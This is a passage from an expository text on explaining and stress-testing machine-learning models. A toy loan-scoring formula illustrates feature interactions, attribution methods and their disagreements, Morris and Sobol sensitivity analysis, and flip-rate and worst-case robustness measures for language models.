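Higgs and colleagues tested this on a case with known physics. They trained a neural network to forecast Lorenz-63, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and it accounted for 99.99% of the variation in unseen data. They then used the equations to calculate what the sensitivities and attributions should be, with a separate reference for each family of methods. The families measured different things rather than approximating one true explanation. The network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best, so accurate forecasts did not guarantee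 that it had learned the right relations.

### Applicant A and inputs that act together

Applicant A has inputs (0.5, 0, 0) and a score of 0.5. Moving loan length or job stability alone to either end of its range leaves the score at 0.5. The gradient is (1, 0, 0). Occlusion and Shapley values against the average applicant both give (0.5, 0, 0). The smallest change that flips the decision lowers only income, by 0.5. Loan length and job stability look irrelevant by every method so far.

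If loan length changes to 0.6 and job stability to −0.6 together, the score becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.22, and the lender refuses the loan.

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes*, a biological study that switches inputs of a model on and off, gives a general formula for the effect of one input in models that include products of pairs of inputs. The effect is the input's own weight plus a term for each partner, and the size of that term depends on the partner's current value. In the lender's formula, the effect of job stability is 2·x2 per unit, which is 1.6 for B and zero for A.

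Four runs measure the interaction of two changes:

f(both changed) − f(only the first changed) − f(only the second changed) + f(neither changed)

For A this is −0.22 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.72. The direction of the changes matters too. Raising both inputs to 0.6 gives a score of 1.22 and an even firmer approval, so an analyst who tried only joint increases would miss the refusal. Twelve inputs make 66 pairs, and testing each pair in all four combinations of up and down takes 264 runs.

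Pairs of inputs may be worth testing when the effects of occluding each input separately do not add up to the effect of occluding both, as with B. This check finds nothing for A, whose two inputs are already at the baseline. A poor straight-line fit can also suggest an interaction. If LIME samples evenly up to 0.5 either side of A, its line accounts for 75% of the variation in the score, and the interaction accounts for the rest. Subject knowledge is often the best guide, since a loan officer would expect an unstable job to matter more on a long loan.

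Inputs that vary together in practice belong in one group, and grouping is also the practical choice for images, where the number of pairs is enormous. Testing pairs can still miss inputs that matter. For example, if a score depends on the product of three inputs and all three are 0, changing any two of them has no effect.

### Random walks from the case

Analysts can also look for joint effects without listing the combinations. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, adapt a technique that engineers use to screen whole models. Their preprint, *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (2025), sets out the steps:

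1. Draw random copies of the case from wider and wider ranges, and choose the range beyond which the model's median output hardly changes. The default is 50 ranges with 1,000 copies each.
2. Pick a random end point within that range.
3. Walk from the case to the end point by changing one input at a time, in random order, and leave each input at its new value.
4. After each change, divide the size of the change in output by the size of the change in that input.
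5. Repeat with new end points and orders, and average the results for each input.

The walks detect the interaction between loan length and job stability when applied to A's score over the full range of the inputs. Whichever of the two changes first has no effect because the other is still at 0, but the second has an effect because the first is no longer at 0. The average effects are 1 for income and 0.5 for each of the others. These averages have no sign, so they show how strongly an input affects the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. The walks also change inputs independently, so they can pass through unrealistic combinations.

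Aggarwal and colleagues report a top-2 accuracy of 95% for SensX on artificial data in which the relevant inputs vary from case to case, against 58% for the best variant of KernelSHAP or integrated gradients. One test of this kind in the preprint has ten inputs. The label depends on either the first four or the next four, according to the value of the tenth, so five inputs are relevant to each case. An explanation passes if its two highest-ranked inputs are both relevant, which random guessing would achieve 22% of the time.

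The result is good evidence that SensX can find locally relevant inputs when the rule changes between cases. Shapley values credit inputs from the inactive rule when the rule changes this way, which may explain part of the gap. But the known answers are based on how the researchers made the labels, and a trained network may have learned something slightly different.

SensX can also handle far more inputs. In the preprint, it was applied to a network that detects smiles in photographs. Each photograph is made up of 150,528 numbers, which form about 11 billion pairs. SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory for one image, while SensX needed at most 10 gigabytes. Each SensX walk took up to seven minutes.

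The researchers then perturbed more and more of the highest-ranked values together until the network's confidence fell below 50%. For one smiling face, this took 1,514 values, or 1% of the image, mostly around the mouth. For a second network, which detects eyeglasses, it took 38,579 values. These are the smallest sets that follow the SensX ranking, but smaller sets that don't follow it might exist. The maps also showed a grid that matched the 16 × 16 patches the networks divide an image into, a sign of bias from the model's design.

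### Checking that an analysis repeats

A gradient comes out the same every time, and so does an exact Shapley calculation with a fixed background. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives a particular logistic regression model the same explanation, while LIME adds random variation of its own. Any method that samples needs a repeat test:

1. Fix the model, the case, the baseline, the step size or sampling width, and the number of samples, and write them down.
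2. Run the explanation several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws.
3. Compare every pair of runs, and record how often the top input changes as well as how well the rankings agree.
4. If the runs disagree too much, increase the number of samples. Four times as many roughly halve the random error.
5. Then vary one of the fixed choices, such as the baseline, and check whether the explanation moves by more than it did between seeds.

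For the third step, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation ρ over all pairs among R runs:

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

Five runs give ten pairs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times on each of 50 cases.

In Patel's study, rankings from reruns on unchanged input had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a broad age band before the model received it. With three equally wide bands, the typical change in the value each method assigned to age was 59 times the rerun variation for KernelSHAP and 3 times for LIME. With ten bands, LIME's value moved by only 6% of its rerun variation, too little to distinguish from chance by comparing two separate LIME runs. The three bands changed the predicted class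 for only 5.8% of people, so the explanation could change even when the decision did not.

Hwang and colleagues found SHAP itself much less repeatable. In one of their examples, a neural network rejects a loan application with high confidence. One SHAP run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, while another run on the same model and applicant lists savings, the checking account and credit history.

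Hwang and colleagues measured how often the top input changed between runs on four data sets, using five random backgrounds of 100 people each. For a neural network and a data set of 45,000 borrowers' records, the top input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the usual top input ranked first in 96–97% of runs. These results probably differ from Patel's for several reasons, including the type of model and the fresh background sample that Hwang and colleagues drew for each run. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and a repeat test needs several runs.

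Forcing the runs to agree can hide the problem. Hwang and colleagues also summarized the background into clusters, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But this in effect changed the comparison group, and for the borrowers' data, the top three inputs often differed from those SHAP found with the full training data as background. For a decision tree, the difference exceeded the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds.

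Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* tests an explanation by hiding random parts of an image 5,000 times and recording how much the prediction and the explanation each change. If the prediction and the explanation are sensitive to different parts of the image, the explanation is suspect, even if repeated runs produce the same explanation.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change which input ranks highest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that this happened with SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. When income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, each may rank first in about half of the retrained models. An applicant's main reason for refusal can then depend on which of several equally good models the bank kept.

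## Moving from a single decision to the whole model

Most of the local methods attributed none of applicant A's approval to loan length or job stability, where A's inputs are (0.5, 0, 0). The imaginary lender would be seriously mistaken to stop collecting both fields on that evidence, because they strongly affect other applicants' scores.

An analysis of one decision supports claims only about that case and the changes the analyst tried. For example, loan length has no effect on A's score, but for someone with a job stability of 0.5, each additional unit of loan length changes the score by 1.

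It may not carry over to larger changes either. At B the gradient is (1, −0.4, 1.6). Suppose B's loan length and job stability both fall by 0.8. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a score of 0.18 + 0.32 − 1.28 = −0.78, a clear refusal. The actual score is 0.5 + 2 × 0 × (−1) = 0.5, an approval, because job stability has no effect on the score when the loan is of average length.

Averaging many local explanations may not show how the model behaves overall. Suppose a longer loan moves an applicant's score in one direction when job stability is above 0 and in the opposite direction when it is below 0. If both cases are equally common, the effects of loan length can average out to zero, even though nearly every applicant's score depends on loan length.

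### What attributions reveal about changes

Unlike a gradient, Shapley values and integrated gradients compare the case with a baseline that may be far away. People often use them to predict how the output would respond if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many kinds of model this can work no better than guessing.

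Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the values add up to the gap between the case's output and the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then the value for an input depends only on that input's own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and LIME do not, so the theorem does not apply to them.

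The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include at least one value outside that neighbourhood, such as a distant training example. Second, whatever behaviour the user asks about near the case, the class of models must contain some that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions do show how the model responds.

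Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Let p be the user's chance of being right about a model that rises, and q the chance of being right about a model that falls, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the attribution already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

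The proof uses pairs of models that the user cannot tell apart. One simple pair is two lenders that score applicants on income alone, with the average applicant (income 0) as the baseline. The first lender's score equals income. The second lender's score rises by 3 per unit of income up to 0.25 and falls by 1 per unit after that. Both lenders give the average applicant a score of 0 and an applicant with an income of 0.5 a score of 0.5, so every complete method assigns income a value of 0.5 in both cases. Yet a higher income would raise this applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

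Adding separate functions of other inputs would not help the user, because linearity keeps income's attribution value the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours near the case and any attribution value, there are two models that have those behaviours and share that value.

The reverse also happens. A third lender matches the first for incomes above 0.25 but gives everyone below that a score of 0.25. Income's value for the same applicant is 0.25 instead of 0.5, even though both lenders respond identically to small changes in this applicant's income.

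The theorem covers only attribution methods that are both complete and linear, so it is narrower than some summaries suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, describes it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient shows whether the output responds to a small enough change. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may not bend as sharply as the second lender.

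They therefore tested networks trained on five tables and three sets of images. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. To find the right answers, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at predicting whether the output would respond strongly at all. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On the images, where each input was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

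Part of the failure on the first question probably comes from the test treating a higher attribution as evidence that raising the input raises the output. With the first lender, someone with an income of −0.5 has an attribution of −0.5, although a higher income would help. The sign depends on both the direction of the effect and which side of the baseline the applicant is on. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline set every input to its minimum instead of its average. Nobody is below the minimum, so in a simple model the sign matches the direction of the effect.

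Correcting for the baseline would not solve the problem in general, as the second lender shows. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example of the risk, a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's result.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. If an applicant asks whether 10% more income would reverse a refusal, running the model once with the higher income answers the question.

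A question about a range of changes takes more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output ever rises by at least ε when one input increases by up to δ, and knows that the output cannot change faster than L per unit. The auditor tries n random values in the range. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real response with a probability of

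1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the term 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs detect a response about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly if several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, the chance that one random query finds the response can be as low as 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect it about 90% of the time.

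These guarantees depend on knowing L, which people rarely do for a trained network. A random forest has no finite L because its output changes in jumps. Without L, the auditor can still run the test, but a "no response" result has no guaranteed error rate.

### When explanation methods disagree

People who use several attribution methods on the same decision often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often run into this. Nearly all of them said that the raw values from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs matter most, in what order and in which direction.

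Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Another, sign agreement, counts only the shared inputs that have the same sign in both explanations. For applicant B, the gradient is (1, −0.4, 1.6) and the Shapley values are (0.5, −0.16, −0.16). The top input is job stability in the first explanation and income in the second, so feature agreement for k = 1 is 0. Across all three inputs, sign agreement is 2/3, because the sign for job stability differs. Both signs are correct, because a steadier job would raise B's score, and B's slightly unstable job lowered it compared with the average applicant's.

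They then compared six methods on records of criminal defendants and loan applicants, on news sentences and on photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For the news sentences, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. Agreement on photographs depended on whether the methods scored whole regions of an image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

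On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures the effect per unit change in the input, while the second also accounts for how far the input is from a baseline, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the pairs measure different quantities.

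Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Someone who chooses by intuition is unlikely to discover that a model relies on something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts at work, seven used their own rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

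Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) explain some of the conflicts in *GRANITE*, which studies methods that replace inputs with baseline or randomly drawn values. They prove that differences between these methods come from how they treat interactions and how they treat inputs that depend on each other. One of their examples resembles the lender's formula, with a term 3·x1·x2 in which x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that averages over x2 gives x1 no effect, while one that keeps x2 at its actual value gives x1 the whole product. Their framework leaves out gradients, so it does not explain every conflict that Krishna and colleagues found.

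Even a single method can give conflicting answers, as Shapley values did for applicant B when the baseline changed. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection in radar images, points out that the result of occlusion also depends on how the analyst covers the image.

Attributions also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 data sets and found that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based and linear models agreed much less with each other.

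*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a related limit for inputs that carry much the same information. If equally good models rank two such inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can match every model, stay the same across models and rank one of the two above the other. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many retrained models, which gives the two inputs similar values and leaves their order undecided. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. The average is useful for studying the data, but it does not describe the particular model that refused an applicant.

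*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense. Analysts should first check whether the methods used the same baseline, way of removing inputs and neighbourhood around the case. If a conflict remains, running the model with the disputed input change can often settle it.

### Why testing from the centre is not enough

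The simplest way to study a whole model is to start from an average case and vary one input at a time, from its lowest to its highest value. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni argued against this practice in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010).

If each input runs from −1 to 1 and a test changes one input at a time from the centre, every point tested lies within a distance of 1 from the centre. With two inputs, a circle of that radius covers 79% of the square of possible cases. With three inputs, a ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent figure is only 0.25%, so nearly all the possible combinations lie outside the region the analyst has tested.

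For the lender, such a test misses the interaction between loan length and job stability, just as changing one input at a time did for applicant A, so the analyst would conclude that the score equals income.

The percentages overstate the problem if real cases seldom fall in the corners, as happens when inputs are strongly correlated. But however the cases are distributed, a test that starts from the centre cannot detect an interaction between inputs, because it changes only one input at a time.

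### Screening inputs with the Morris method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a method that needs few model runs to find the inputs that hardly matter. Like SensX, it takes a walk that changes one input at a time and leaves each at its new value, but it starts from a random point instead of a particular case. Each change gives one elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the change in input, with its sign kept. The analyst repeats the walk r times from new starting points.

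A walk through the lender's formula might start with income at −0.5, loan length at 0.4 and job stability at 0.6, where the score is −0.02. Raising loan length by 0.5 increases the score to 0.58, an effect of 1.2 per unit. Raising income by 0.5 then increases it to 1.08, an effect of 1 per unit. Lowering job stability by 0.5 then reduces it to 0.18, an effect of 1.8 per unit. If another walk changes loan length when job stability is −0.6, its effect is −1.2 per unit.

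The analyst computes the mean, the mean absolute value and the standard deviation of each input's r effects. A mean absolute value near zero suggests that the input hardly matters. A large standard deviation suggests that the input's effect depends on other inputs or changes along its own range. The original method used the mean and the standard deviation, and later researchers added the mean absolute value because positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean.

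If job stability (x3) varies evenly from −1 to 1, the effects of loan length, 2·x3, cancel out and average 0. Their mean absolute value is 1, the same as for income, and their spread is about 1.15. Income's spread is 0 because its effect is always 1. An analyst who looked only at the mean would drop loan length and job stability.

Each walk takes d + 1 runs for a model with d inputs, so an analysis with r walks takes r(d + 1) runs. Analysts typically use about 4 to 15 walks. Ten walks take 40 runs for the lender's model, which has 3 inputs, and 130 for a model with 12 inputs.

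Such small samples give rough estimates. With ten walks, the estimated mean absolute effect of loan length would typically be off by about 0.18. The estimate also depends on the grid on which Morris moved the inputs. With four levels (−1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1), the expected figure for loan length is 4/3, because half the grid points lie at the ends of the range. These errors matter little for setting aside inputs with almost no effect, but they are too large for a precise ranking.

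### Dividing up the variance with Sobol indices

Sobol indices take more runs but give a more exact answer. The analyst first chooses a distribution for the inputs. The output then varies from case to case, and its variance measures how much. If the inputs are independent, this variance divides exactly into separate parts:

Var(f) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

Vᵢ is the part from input i alone, Vᵢⱼ is the extra part from the interaction of inputs i and j, and so on up to the interaction of all d inputs. There are 2ᵈ − 1 parts in total, so analysts usually report two numbers for each input.

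The **first-order index** is the share of the variance that comes from the input alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

To understand the formula, imagine grouping applicants by loan length and taking each group's average score. The index measures how much these averages differ.

The **total index** also counts every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

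This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except xᵢ.

For the lender, suppose the three inputs are independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1. Each then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. Income contributes 1/3 to the variance of the score, and the product 2·x2·x3 contributes 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The total variance is 3/9 + 4/9 = 7/9.

Income therefore has a first-order index of (1/3) / (7/9) = 3/7. Loan length has a first-order index of 0, because the average score is 0 at every loan length, and the same is true of job stability. The interaction between these two inputs accounts for the remaining 4/7 of the variation in scores, so each has a total index of 4/7, even though both seemed irrelevant for applicant A.

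The total indices add up to 11/7 because the interaction counts towards both inputs. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) describes Shapley effects, which divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For independent inputs, these effects lie between the first-order and total indices, and they add up to 1.

| Measure | Income | Loan length | Job stability |
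|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at applicant A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean elementary effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of effects | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| First-order index | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Shapley effect | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

All three inputs have the same mean absolute effect, but income has the lowest total index. The rankings differ because variance depends on squared effects, which gives more weight to the large effects of loan length on applicants with very stable or very unstable jobs.

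For most models nobody can calculate the indices by hand, so analysts estimate them:

1. Draw two independent tables of N random cases and run the model on both.
2. For each input, copy the first table, replace that input's column with the column from the second table, and run the model again.
3. For the total index, compare each copy with the first table. Only one input differs, so half the average squared difference in output estimates the numerator of Tᵢ.
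4. For the first-order index, compare each copy with the second table. They share only one input, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of Sᵢ.

For example, suppose a row of the first table contains applicant B's inputs, which score 0.18, and we replace the loan length with −0.5 from the second table. The new score is 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.7. Half the squared difference between the two scores is 0.135. Over many rows, this value averages 4/9, and dividing by 7/9 gives 4/7.

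The procedure takes N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, that is 5,000 runs for the lender and 14,000 for a model with 12 inputs. At this N, the estimated total index of loan length would typically be within about 0.03 of the true value. For a slow model with many inputs, an analyst can use Morris screening first and calculate Sobol indices only for the inputs that remain.

The analyst also has to choose whether to analyze the score or the decision. For the lender's score, both of income's indices are 43%. For the yes-or-no decision, income alone accounts for about 35% of the variance, but its total index is about 68%, because the cut-off at 0 creates new interactions. A modest increase in income cannot change the decision when the product term has already pushed the score far above or below 0.

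Inputs that matter only through interactions also occur in models trained on real data. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict hourly rentals in a public bike scheme from ten inputs, including the hour and the temperature. Another input, whether it was a working day, contributed only through interactions. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. An analyst who ranked inputs by first-order index could have dropped an input that changes the daily pattern.

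### What whole-model averages hide

A Sobol index averages over everyone, so it may not describe any particular group well. Across the whole model, income accounts for 3/7 of the variance in the lender's scores. Among applicants whose loan length is between −0.2 and 0.2, it accounts for 95%. Among those with the longest loans, from 0.8 to 1, it accounts for 24% and job stability alone accounts for 76%. Reporting only the whole-model figure would mislead people in both groups.

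One response is to divide the cases into regions where the effects are simpler. Herbinger and colleagues do this with a decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce disagreement between two explanation methods. On the bike data, three levels of splits (at most eight regions) left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement across three types of model and several pairs of methods.

The approach works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and other days. But in the lender's formula, the effect of loan length changes gradually with job stability. Splitting at a job stability of 0 reduces the variance due to their interaction from 4/9 to 1/9, and splitting into four equal ranges reduces it to 1/36. More regions bring the methods' results closer together but leave the reader with more explanations to understand.

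The indices also depend on the distribution the analyst assumes. Suppose the lender stops offering short loans, so loan length is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total variance is still 7/9, but job stability's first-order index rises from 0 to 3/7, because a steadier job now helps almost everybody. Loan length's total index falls from 4/7 to 1/7. The indices changed even though the formula didn't, so an index calculated on last year's customers may not describe how the model treats next year's.

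Correlated inputs make the swapped columns produce unrealistic cases, and they also complicate the indices. Suppose a score depends on x1 alone, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, with both following bell curves. Knowing x2 predicts most of the score, so its first-order index is 0.9², or 81%, even though the model doesn't use it. Its total index is 0, because x2 adds nothing once the analyst knows x1. For x1, the first-order index is 100% and the total index is only 19%. The variance no longer divides into separate parts, and an input's total index can be smaller than its first-order index.

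Shapley effects still add up to 1 in this case, which makes them attractive for correlated data. But like one version of SHAP, they assign importance to an input the model doesn't use, giving x1 about 0.6 and x2 about 0.4. An auditor who wants to know which fields the model uses should check the total indices or change the inputs directly.

### Combining local and global analysis

Borgonovo and colleagues propose an intermediate "glocal" analysis, which calculates explanations for many individuals and examines how they vary before averaging them. They use a version of Shapley values whose average over all individuals equals the Shapley effects for the whole model. The analyst can plot the individual values against an input such as age to look for patterns.

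They tried this on a neural network that predicts medical insurance premiums from ten characteristics of 986 people. The network accounted for 80% of the variance in premiums on test data. Age was the most important input overall, but for people aged 30 to 40, whether they had had an organ transplant mattered most. Calculating the individual values from the data without the network gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the pattern was not produced by the network alone. The results for small groups are less certain, because few people in a sample of this size are likely to have both a given age and a rare condition.

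A second analysis compared each person with an imaginary average policyholder. Age lowered the predicted premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50. These opposite effects would partly cancel in a simple average. The individual values in the first analysis come from squared differences, which don't show whether an input raises or lowers the premium, so the two analyses complement each other.

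The study also found that, of all pairs of characteristics, being over 50 and having had at least two operations raised the premium most relative to the average policyholder. Across the whole data set, though, age and the number of operations carried overlapping information. An insurer might therefore be able to drop one of the two with little loss of accuracy, even though their combination has a large effect on some people's premiums.

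### When to analyse a single decision

Borgonovo and colleagues advise choosing the scale of an analysis to suit its purpose, using local methods to explain the difference between two individual predictions and global methods to find out which inputs matter overall. They point out that a policyholder, a regulator and an insurer can each need a different analysis of the same model.

A person who contests a refusal needs an analysis of that refusal. Suppose the lender refuses a third applicant, who has inputs (−0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and a score of −0.02. Raising job stability by 0.02 or income by 0.03 would reverse the decision. Extending the loan to its maximum length would not reverse it, because the score would then be exactly 0. The applicant could not learn any of this from the total indices of 3/7, 4/7 and 4/7.

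Even a local explanation needs checking before anyone acts on it. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest that policyholders over 50 who see that weight is an important factor could decide to lose weight to reduce their premium. Their Shapley values compare the person with the highest premium at a given age to the person with the lowest. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' argument, such a value does not guarantee that a lower weight would reduce the premium. The insurer can check by running the model with the lower weight and all other inputs unchanged.

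The same applicant may also need a wider analysis if the complaint is about how the lender treats a whole group. For example, checking whether the lender penalizes people in unstable jobs requires comparing scores across many applicants. In the lender's formula, an unstable job lowers the score on longer-than-average loans and raises it on shorter ones, so the answer would depend on the length of the loan.

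## Measuring how easily decisions change

An auditor may know which inputs a model relies on without knowing how often small changes to those inputs would change its decisions. Applicant B is still approved if job stability falls by 0.1 but not if it falls by 0.12, and the lender may have thousands of customers this close to the cut-off or hardly any. To find out, the auditor has to apply label-preserving perturbations to many cases and summarize the results in a number. Several such numbers are in common use, and they can give very different impressions of the same model.

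Suppose a language model answers four multiple-choice questions, each in five wordings that mean the same. Wording 1 is the original.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Times right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | right | 5 |
| Question 2 | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 |
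| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

### Flip rate and stability

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change under a perturbation. Between wordings 1 and 3, the answers to questions 2 and 3 change, so the flip rate is at least 50%. It is 75% if the answer to question 4 also changes from one wrong answer to another. A model's average stability is 1 minus its average flip rate.

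Neither number means much without a margin of error. If n independent cases give a flip rate of f, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical exam questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them (interval 12.6% to 17.2%).

Altered copies of the same image are not independent. Six copies of each of 100 images make 600 comparisons, and at a flip rate of 10% the formula gives a margin of 2.4 points. If copies of the same image tend to flip together, the true margin can approach 5.9 points, the margin for 100 comparisons. The bootstrap is a safer method. It draws images at random with replacement, keeping each image's copies together, and recalculates the flip rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate varies.

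The formula also fails when nothing flips, because it then gives a margin of zero. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that 21 identical answers in a row are still compatible with a 13% chance of a different answer on each run.

A flip rate depends on the cases chosen as well as on the model. Huang and Zhang asked language models to judge 240 short moral stories, then replied with a line that disagreed without adding facts. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's repeated answers were divided (at least 4 of 21 on the minority side) than on stories where they were unanimous. Suppose the effect is 50 points on divided cases and 10 points on clear ones. For the same model, a test with 10% divided cases would then show an effect of 14 points, and a test with 50% would show 30 points.

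### Changes in accuracy and confidence

Many studies report only how far accuracy falls, which hides changes that cancel out. In the example, accuracy is 50% under both wording 1 and wording 3, even though at least half the answers changed. Question 2 went from wrong to right, and question 3 went from right to wrong. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, reports that extra spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 points on a set of 1,172 science questions. That is a net loss of about four questions, which could come from four answers changing from right to wrong, or from many more changes in both directions.

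One remedy is to track only the answers that were right before the change. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) describes this measure, robust accuracy, as the share of those answers that are still right afterward. For wording 3 it is 50%, because the model originally got questions 1 and 3 right, and only its answer to question 1 stayed right.

More accurate models also cannot flip between right and wrong answers as often. For tests that reorder the options of multiple-choice questions, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a maximum flip rate of K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. With four options and 95% accuracy, the answers to at most 20% of questions can flip. The study divides the observed flip rate by this maximum to compare models of different accuracy more fairly.

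In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings each and had a language model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread between wordings, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation. They call this a scaling law, but a similar ceiling may explain part of it, because an instruction whose average is close to 100 cannot have a large spread.

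Averaging over different kinds of test can also mislead. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at the most severe of five levels of alteration. Accuracy declined gradually over the first four levels, then dropped sharply at the fifth, which contained questions with impossible premises. Those questions test whether a model can recognize that a question has no valid answer, which is a different skill from coping with a typo.

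To measure changes in confidence that cause no flip, Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities P before the change and Q after it:

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

This measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.014 when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues found that measures of this kind detected real effects far better than flip rates did. These measures require access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide.

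*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test on French text, shows that accuracy and confidence can move in different directions. Heavy keyboard typos reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-27B less than light ones did, but they worsened its log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability.

### The worst case, and why random changes miss it

Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every change the analyst tried. In the example, it is 25%, even though the model scores at least 50% on each wording. The average over all wordings, 55%, is the useful figure for a service whose users phrase things in many ways. The worst case matters more when a single error has serious consequences, or when someone can try several wordings and keep the one that gets the answer they want.

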